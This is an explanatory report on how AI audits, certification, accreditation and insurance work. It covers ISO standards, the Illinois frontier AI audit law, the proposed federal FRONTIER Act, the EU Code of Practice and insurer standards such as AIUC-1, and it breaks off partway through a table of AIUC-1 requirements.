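# Mandated AI audits and insurance: what accredited auditors would need to verify

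## Audits, certificates, accreditation and insurance: how each works

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the signatories of its voluntary AI safety accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, Reuters reported. There is no agreed standard for that work, and Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the accord prescribes no single testing method.

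In an audit, an independent party systematically checks whether a company or its product meets stated criteria and gives a written conclusion. Accountants developed the practice for company accounts, and other trades have since adapted it. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a UK government paper, defines assurance, the broader term, as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. In AI, such checks could apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and to the much larger number of businesses that rent those models and build them into products or use them in their work. The definitions are the same for both, but a small business is a simpler example.

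Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent to online shops. The agent runs on a model that the vendor rents from a frontier developer. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. A person must approve any refund above $200 before the agent pays it. That approval step is a control, the auditors' word for a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure.

### Audit, attestation, certification, accreditation

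If a large retailer wants proof before it buys, the vendor can commission an audit. The auditor takes a set of criteria, such as the vendor's own refund policy, checks the logs and the software, talks to the staff who approve refunds, and reports where practice departs from policy. The result can be a long report for the vendor's managers or one of the shorter documents that outsiders tend to prefer.

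For an attestation, the vendor makes a written claim, for instance that between January and June its agent paid no refund above $200 without a person's approval. A practitioner, usually at an accounting firm, tests the claim and signs a statement on whether the vendor has stated it fairly against named criteria. The attestation covers only that claim, so it would not show whether the agent also promised customers nonexistent discounts during those six months.

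In certification, a third party, the certifier, examines the vendor against a published standard and issues a certificate that a product, a system or the organisation conforms to it. The retailer then does not need to read the vendor's claims one by one, but it does need to know what the standard covers.

Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher-level body that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a named task. A vendor that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO 42001" is misusing the term, because vendors obtain certificates and only the bodies that issue certificates or test results obtain accreditation. The distinction matters because a certifier can sell certificates without being accredited.

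Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly than accountants do. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as any statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Certification and accreditation are both kinds of attestation under this definition. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the definition with a note that the assurance does not of itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If the certified agent pays a fraudster, the certificate alone gives the retailer no claim against the certifier. The retailer needs a contract, a lawsuit or an insurance policy to recover money.

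### The chain above the certificate

BSI, the British standards body, also issues certificates. If the vendor applied for one against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, BSI's auditors would examine how the vendor assigns responsibility for the agent, assesses its risks, controls changes to it and corrects failures. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, has assessed BSI's technical capability and recognised it as competent to issue these certificates. BSI (2025) announced that accreditation and one from the Dutch accreditor RvA on 17 November 2025, and BSI (2026) reported a third, from the American accreditor ANAB, in March 2026.

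Accreditation bodies examine one another in this scheme, and no regulator sits above UKAS. Every four years a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews UKAS's policies, procedures and services and spends at least a week on site, according to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*. The last review ended in November 2024 and the next is due in November 2028. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each accepts the results of the others' accredited certifiers and laboratories as technically equivalent. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run the worldwide arrangement in place of two older bodies, as it announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). ANAB has signed the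 arrangement, as UKAS has, so an American buyer ought to take a British certificate seriously.

Each link has its own standard.

| Who | Standard | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, or a frontier developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Set up, run and keep improving a management system for AI |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audit and certify with competence, impartiality and consistency |
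| The same certifier, when the subject is AI | ISO/IEC 42006 | Meet additional rules on auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest and audit time |
| Certifier of products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify the product itself, competently and impartially, against set requirements |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Use competent staff and valid methods, and account for measurement uncertainty |
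| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Assess certifiers and laboratories competently and impartially |
| Practitioner who signs an attestation | ISAE 3000 | Be independent, use suitable criteria, gather enough evidence and give a written conclusion |

The first and fourth rows differ much more than the table suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation runs its AI work. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists its areas as leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. A vendor can hold a valid certificate while its agent makes expensive mistakes, provided it has a working process for finding and correcting them. Certifying the agent itself would fall under ISO/IEC 17065, and someone would first have to write down what a customer-service agent must and must not do. ISO (2025) notes that certifiers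 can build its rules for AI auditors into such product schemes.

Those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, date only from July 2025. The contents list in ISO's preview of the standard includes clauses on conflicts of interest, generic and specific technical competence, surveillance after certification, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. Fourteen of the 31 pages go to two annexes on audit time, one with the rules and one with worked examples. That level of detail makes sense because the client pays for the auditor's days, which gives a certifier competing on price an incentive to sell fewer of them. An accredited management-system certificate normally runs for three years, with at least one surveillance visit a year in between.

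Laboratories provide a measured result, which neither kind of certifier does. Suppose the vendor wants a laboratory to confirm that its agent resists at least 95% of attempts to trick it into an improper refund. The laboratory makes 500 attempts and the agent resists 480, or 96%. Whether that is a pass depends on the decision rule. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 94% to 97%, so the agent passes if the rule uses only the measured rate but fails if the whole range must be above 95%. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that gives a pass or fail must use a defined rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty, as the accreditation body PJLA explains in *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026). An insurer who is told only that the agent passed should ask which rule the laboratory used.

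Accountants are not part of this chain. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Practitioners who use it do not need accreditation from UKAS or ANAB. They answer instead to their professional bodies and, in many countries, to a public regulator.

In July 2025 BSI warned that "hundreds" of "unchecked" groups were selling AI audits and that many of them also developed AI, according to a Financial Times story that Armilla AI reposted as *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on 'wild west' operators* (2025). The number deserves some caution because BSI sells certification and was about to launch ISO/IEC 42006, and Armilla sells AI insurance. The problem is still real, because a buyer who cannot judge an AI agent usually cannot judge an AI auditor either. Accreditation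 exists so that buyers don't have to assess the auditor themselves.

Accreditation covers only a stated scope. In *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), Global ACI advises regulators to demand certificates from bodies accredited "for the relevant standard and scope", and offers a model clause with that wording. A certifier that UKAS has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 has shown that it can audit an AI management system. That accreditation does not test whether the certifier can tell if a frontier developer's safeguards would stop a model from breaking into other people's computers. A legislator who copied the clause into a frontier-safety law today would have no agreed standard to name in it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found a milder form of this problem across the whole AI assurance market: the standards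 that could support accredited certification were "limited in number and scope". It expected accreditation to do little for quality in the near term.

### Criteria, and how strong a conclusion is

Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor judges against, and they can come from a standard, a law or a company's own published policy. The UK government's guide to assurance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "No refund above $200 is paid without a named person's approval" meets these requirements. "The agent is safe" fails nearly all of them, since two competent auditors could look at the same logs and disagree.

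Criteria can be clear enough to audit against and still demand too little. If the vendor's policy allowed the agent to refund $20,000 unsupervised, an auditor could truthfully conclude that the vendor had followed its policy in every case. Auditing a frontier developer against its own safety framework has the same limitation.

An assurance practitioner can give a conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the claim is fairly stated." Limited assurance takes less work and leads to a negative statement, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the claim is wrong." For the vendor's refund claim, limited assurance might mean interviews and a review of the monthly totals. Reasonable assurance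 would add testing a sample of individual refunds, trying to bypass the approval step, and checking who can change the $200 threshold. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level, so an underwriter has no basis in the standard for taking "reasonable" to mean 95% certain.

An auditor can test a control's design or its operating effectiveness. Testing the design of the approval step means asking whether it would stop an improper refund if it worked as intended, which the auditor can answer on a single day from the code and the written procedure. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor needs records showing whether the step worked throughout a period. Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the refunds above $200 at random and finds an approval for every one. The failure rate could still be almost 5%, because at a 5% rate a sample of 60 would contain no failures about one time in twenty (0.95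 to the power of 60 is 0.046). To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 refunds, all with approvals. With AI, the records can also become outdated when the model changes. If the frontier developer replaces the underlying model in April, the records from January to March describe an agent that the vendor no longer sells.

### What an underwriter does with the evidence

An underwriter is the person at an insurer who decides which risks to take and on what terms. Audit evidence can affect several of these decisions. Its crudest use is to refuse a policy to any vendor without a certificate. It can also affect the price, the limit (the most the insurer will pay) and the deductible that policies usually include (the first part of any loss, which the vendor bears itself), as well as the policy's exclusions and conditions. Exclusions remove whole categories of loss from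 the policy, such as refunds paid while the approval step was switched off. Conditions are duties the vendor must keep to while the cover runs, such as telling the insurer within 30 days when it changes the underlying model, or commissioning a fresh test after each change. The British technology industry's trade association, techUK, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers already take assurance practices into account in coverage decisions, but its remark does not measure how often they do so.

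Price is where the evidence has to become a number. Suppose the underwriter believes that the vendor has a 2% chance in any year of a single $5 million loss, and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000.

That sum only covers claims. The insurer also has salaries, brokers' commissions and a profit to find, and if those take 35% of the premium, claims must fit into the remaining 65%:

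premium = $100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $154,000.

Adding 35% to the expected loss, the natural mistake, gives $135,000, of which only $87,750 would be left for claims.

The premium is only as reliable as the 2% estimate. At 1% it is about $77,000, and at 4% it is about $308,000. It also depends on the policy's terms. With a limit of $2 million, the insurer's expected loss falls to $40,000 and the premium to about $62,000, while the vendor bears the other $3 million of the loss. The same calculation gives a rough value for an audit. If evidence that the approval step works persuaded the underwriter to halve the probability from 2% to 1%, the vendor would save about $77,000 a year, and any audit that cost less would pay for itself.

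No insurer wants to write just one such policy. With a thousand of them, it expects 20 losses and $100 million in claims a year, and in about two years out of three the number of losses will be between 16 and 24. This predictability depends on vendors failing independently of one another, which is doubtful when many rent the same model. It also depends on having a loss history to estimate the 2% annual loss rate, which insurers of AI mostly lack.

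An insurer that has estimated the average loss correctly can still lose money through moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. Once covered, the vendor might raise the approval threshold from $200 to $2,000 to save on staff. Deductibles reduce this incentive by leaving part of each loss with the vendor. Policy conditions can forbid the change, but someone has to check compliance during the policy year, and evidence of operating effectiveness helps them do so.

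Adverse selection occurs before a policy is signed, when the insurer cannot tell good risks from bad and the worst risks are the keenest to buy. Suppose half of all vendors have a 1% chance of the $5 million loss and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that sees only the average charges everyone $154,000. The careful vendors, whose own risk would justify $77,000, begin to drop out, while the careless ones, whose risk would justify $231,000, stay. If only the careless vendors remain, the insurer has set aside $100,000 per policy for claims but expects to pay $150,000. An audit before the policy begins can separate the two groups if it measures something that differs between them. A certificate that both groups can obtain equally easily does not help the insurer tell them apart.

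### Who should set the terms

Supporters of a legal mandate argue that companies will not accept a thorough audit, or let outsiders see unfavorable results, unless the law requires it. Others would let insurers set the requirements, reasoning that insurers have their own money at risk and so have reason to use only the checks that predict losses. A third group would develop standards first, because without agreed criteria and reliable measurements, neither legislatures nor insurers can know what they are asking auditors to certify.

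## The case for requiring independent audits by law

The first argument for a legal mandate is that outsiders cannot tell whether a frontier developer's safety claims are true without details of its security, training and safety tests. Developers have good reasons to keep these details confidential, because thieves, attackers and competitors could use them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting independent experts see the confidential material under secure conditions and publish their conclusions. They doubt that having developers publish more would be enough, since much of the relevant information should stay confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

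The paper also argues that companies should not assess themselves, because self-assessment has "a checkered track record in many industries." Financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains all get stricter outside scrutiny than AI does.

Some developers already allow outside testing, but on terms they negotiate. The contracts rarely become public, and a developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish. A developer that dislikes the findings can decline to renew the contract. Signatories to the White House accord could likewise dismiss their auditors without breaking any law. Supporters of a mandate want to stop developers from dropping auditors in this way.

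Brundage and his co-authors make eight recommendations in their paper, but none is a general legal duty to undergo an audit. To speed adoption, they would have governments require audits in public procurement and settle which AI risks insurers may exclude.

Some of the paper's 48 authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which takes funding from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents with audits. Two of the company's staff are also authors. One recommendation is that governments buying AI should require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks, which would directly enlarge the AI insurance market. Other authors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could do some of the auditing. The argument about confidentiality holds regardless of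 who makes it, but the estimate of how much auditing the world needs deserves more caution.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had transparency laws for frontier developers, but neither law has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

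The duty falls on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A business that rents such a model to run a customer-service agent has no audit duty under the Act, however large it is.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. From January 2028, each large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using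 models inside the company.

The developer must hire a third party once a year to audit its compliance with this part of the Act. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must disclose the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

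The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Financial auditors usually set materiality as a sum of money, often a percentage of profit, and judge errors against it. There is no such threshold for a safety test that a developer ran a week late, so one auditor might call the delay a material deviation and another might leave it out of the report.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and they don't cover whether a safeguard stops a model from helping to build a weapon. Accountants' attestation standards fit better, but they too depend on suitable criteria. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor gives limited or reasonable assurance, so auditors could find substantial compliance after doing very different amounts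 of work.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. No public body has to confirm that competence, and the Act does not require a licence or accreditation.

The Act forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Brundage and his co-authors ask for further safeguards that the Act lacks, including cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors and standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for a lenient firm.

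Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can also request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the whole report.

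A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins. Only the Attorney General can sue. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so a critical audit report could supply the evidence for a case.

### What an Illinois audit can establish

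An auditor working under the Act can determine whether the company complied with the Act and its own framework. The Act requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not specify what those thresholds should be.

Two developers might both test whether their models can give expert help with a biological weapon. One promises extra safeguards if a model completes 5% of the test tasks, the other only if it completes 50%. If each keeps its promise, both can get a clean report, although the second accepts far more risk. The auditor can't easily raise this in its recommendations either, because the Act limits those to improving "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

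This gives developers a reason to promise little. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate" testing is much harder to violate than one that lists the tests. A developer can also loosen its framework during the year, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is public embarrassment, which may matter to companies that sell to banks and governments.

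A check on conformity is still useful. Published safety policies are often the only commitments outsiders can hold a developer to, but outsiders cannot see whether staff ran the promised tests or whether a manager overruled them. An auditor with access to the records can find out both. The Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not expressly mention staff or computer systems, so a cautious developer might take "materials" to mean only documents.

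The law is useful to insurers only for some policies. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An underwriter covering a frontier developer against a disaster of that size would learn something about the developer's controls from the audit. The audit would be of almost no use for insuring an online shop against improper refunds by its AI agent, because it covers neither the shop nor that kind of loss.

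### Europe and Congress

Other mandates, proposed or in force, differ mainly in what the outsider has to judge.

| Measure | Who faces the check | What the outsider judges | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's capabilities and safeguards, by testing | Mainly before release | Voluntary, in use |
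| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Developers above 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act: assessment | Those above $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | At least every six months | Bill |
| Cantwell framework | Developers of "covered models" | Conformity with future federal standards | Before release | Outline |

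The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to testing their most capable models and also having qualified independent evaluators test them. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early, including by a public call, and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception allows for the possibility that there may not be enough evaluators.

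Europe's outside evaluators examine a model, so they might find a dangerous capability that the Illinois auditor, who examines a company's compliance, would never look for. But they might miss that the company ignored its own release rules. Both the Code and the Illinois Act let each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, though in Europe the Commission's AI Office can question those criteria.

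The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than either. The bill has two tiers of outside checks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would need a yearly compliance audit, in wording very close to Illinois's. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers could not make their commitments as weak as they wanted.

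The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a term California uses for auditors the state designates. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license IVOs. An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

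This does require the auditor to assess risk itself, which is very hard. On the simplest reading, the IVO would compare a model's expected benefits with its expected harm. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. The IVO would have to tell a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened, and the bill gives no method for doing so.

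An applicant for an IVO licence must submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete, or if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

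Each assessment report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Insurers may care more that licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An insurer that paid for a disaster could not recover the money from a careless IVO, whose main penalty would be losing its licence.

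Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. OpenAI supports its third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to take over the committee. The bill's ideas have a fair chance of returning because it has sponsors from both parties.

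If the federal bill did pass, developers might be able to comply with it instead of Illinois's law. The state allows this for a designated federal law whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The bill would also pre-empt state law in three specific functions, as the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that would require audits before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer could release several models between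 yearly audits.

An audit before release can prevent harm, but less evidence is available then. The auditor can examine the design of the safeguards and test them in a laboratory, but the records that would show their operating effectiveness do not exist until customers are using the model. The continuous testing Cantwell calls for would supply some of the missing evidence.

NIST's role is also unsettled. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the reliance on NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary and companies help to write it. That advantage would largely disappear if an auditor had to confirm that a model met the standard before its developer could release it.

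Businesses that deploy AI may also be affected. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's note for health insurers, warns that they might have to scrutinise AI in the products they buy. The audit before release would still fall on developers, however. The proposed framework itself is only an outline, without statutory text. Its prospects improved in November, when, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won 56 Senate seats. Cantwell could return as committee chair in January.

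### Can a mandate come before the criteria?

A legislature can order a company to hire an auditor by a certain date, but the order does not give the auditor a standard to measure the company against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the audits required under OpenAI's plan for federal regulation would rely on methods that do not yet exist. It adds that the private assessors would have to start from scratch and that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent.

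Auditors may check only what is easy to check, such as whether a committee met, a policy exists and someone signed the release form. Customers and politicians may then take a clean report as proof that the model is safe, which could leave them worse informed than they would be without an audit. Brundage and his co-authors list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent problems. They also concede that the top two of their four AI Assurance Levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

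Some supporters of regulation would therefore have the government write the criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes binding federal safety standards the "keystone", with the checks to follow. That answers the objection if the government can write good standards soon, but developers would go unaudited until it does.

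Other supporters reply that criteria develop through practice. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs and has a co-author on the Brundage paper, argues that accountable verifiers work better than rules fixed in advance. Its argument appears in *What They're Saying*, Capitol Releases' collection of endorsements for the FRONTIER Act. The best precedent for this view is accounting. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, but American accountants did not adopt a formal set of generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. In 1938, a scandal revealed that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had neither inspected the inventory nor written to the customers. The profession made both checks standard the following year.

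The precedent supports a mandate only in part. Accountants in 1933 already had centuries of bookkeeping behind them, and many listed companies already hired auditors. Accountants could also learn from failures, since a company that reports assets it doesn't have tends to run out of cash eventually. A developer with weak safeguards against a catastrophe may go for years without a catastrophe, and an auditor who missed the weakness would look as good as a careful one. Practice is therefore likely to produce sound criteria for records, access rules and incident reporting well before it produces sound criteria for judging how much catastrophic risk remains.

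It also matters who collects the lessons. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary would see every IVO's methods and could revise the minimum requirements. In Illinois, auditors would have to learn mostly from one another's redacted reports. The state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report on safety incidents and any changes it recommends to the law, but the first report is not due until January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

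## The case for letting insurers set the requirements

An insurer that covers an AI agent loses money when the agent's safeguards fail, while legislators do not lose money from the failures they overlook. The insurer therefore has a reason to find out which safeguards work, to charge more where they are missing, and to change its requirements when claims show that they were wrong.

Rune Kvist argues that insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that helps to fund AVERI. He thinks top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that developers are already backing away from their voluntary commitments. A vendor whose agent passes an audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers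 can get cheaper insurance for cars with airbags. Kvist also predicts a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030, but he would profit from it, so the forecast deserves less weight than the argument.

Insurers can also change requirements faster than legislatures can. Liability policies commonly last a year, so an insurer can rewrite its conditions at each renewal. AIUC revises AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing. AIUC will have had time for about six revisions between the signing of the Illinois Act and the start of its audit duty. But frequent revision means that agents certified in January and in July have met different requirements, which makes it harder to learn from their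 later losses.

An insurer has reason to require safeguards only against losses its policy covers. Suppose the refund vendor has cover with a $2 million limit. Its insurer loses $2 million whether the agent pays fraudsters $5 million or $50 million, so it has no financial reason to insist on a safeguard that prevents only the larger loss. A liability insurer also doesn't pay for harm that its customer has no legal duty to compensate. For this reason, in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society together, expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, not every kind of AI risk.

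### What insurers sell in late 2026

A business that deploys AI agents can already buy a useful amount of cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. That is ten times the loss in the refund example. Testudo, a British insurer affiliated with Lloyd's of London, and Armilla specialise in AI risks.

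Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from large estimates, but even a $10 billion judgment would be 200 times Munich Re's maximum cover. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Some industry officials want the U.S. government to provide a backstop.

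Developers buy smaller specialist policies, partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. These policies are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because an insurer whose loss is capped at $50 million has little reason to study larger losses.

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry falls under silent cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither name nor exclude AI losses. The broker Aon puts the share above 90%. These policies set no explicit AI terms, and an underwriter who did not consider AI when writing a shop's liability policy will not have asked whether a person approves refunds issued by the shop's AI agent.

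Insurers can end the ambiguity by excluding AI losses. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others, including one for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that could use the existing exclusions, but they may not have applied them to any customer. AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, as many insurers do.

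Nick Studer, who runs the broking arm of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. It negotiates for buyers, who want broad cover, but Studer conceded that AI agents create new exposures that brokers, insurers and clients must work out together.

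Exclusions could help or hurt the case for insurer-led requirements. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check its customers' AI agents. But a business that loses its silent cover may buy a specialist policy, and specialist insurers often run simulated tests before they offer one. Exclusions would therefore lead to more testing only if enough businesses replaced the lost cover.

Insurers might also put pressure on executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested how this could strengthen the voluntary accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. That might make executives fix problems sooner, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from writing problems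 down.

### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Insurance is voluntary, and a developer may have good financial reasons to go without it, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

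In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm it causes, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. Courts could also award punitive damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. Suppose one kind of failure causes a hundred $10 million accidents for every $100 billion catastrophe. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would make the developer pay the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance so that they could pay such awards. A developer that could not get insurance for a dangerous model could not lawfully deploy it.

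In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a liability scheme for AI based on the one for nuclear power. Only frontier developers, not businesses that rent their models, would be liable for catastrophic AI accidents and for events that could easily have become catastrophic. The liability would be strict but capped, and developers would have to insure it. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. He presents the scheme as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

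Both proposals would subject developers to an insurer's scrutiny, but the size of the market limits how much cover a law could require. At Munich Re's maximum of $50 million per policy, a developer required to hold $10 billion in cover would need 200 separate policies, and one disaster could trigger all of them. A requirement of $50 million would be easy to meet but would leave almost all the losses from a catastrophe uninsured. Because insurers have so little loss data, they also tend to protect themselves by setting low limits, which gives them less reason to prevent the largest losses.

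*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) addresses the risk that private insurers can't carry. It proposes that the government indemnify developers and charge them fees based on their risk, which experts would estimate in surveys. This could fill the gap in insurers' capacity, but a public body would again set the terms, which supporters of insurance hoped to avoid.

### From the standard to the policy: AIUC-1

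AIUC-1 is the most developed example of insurance-linked requirements for businesses that sell or deploy agents. Its July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force across six domains. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces that release in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
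| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
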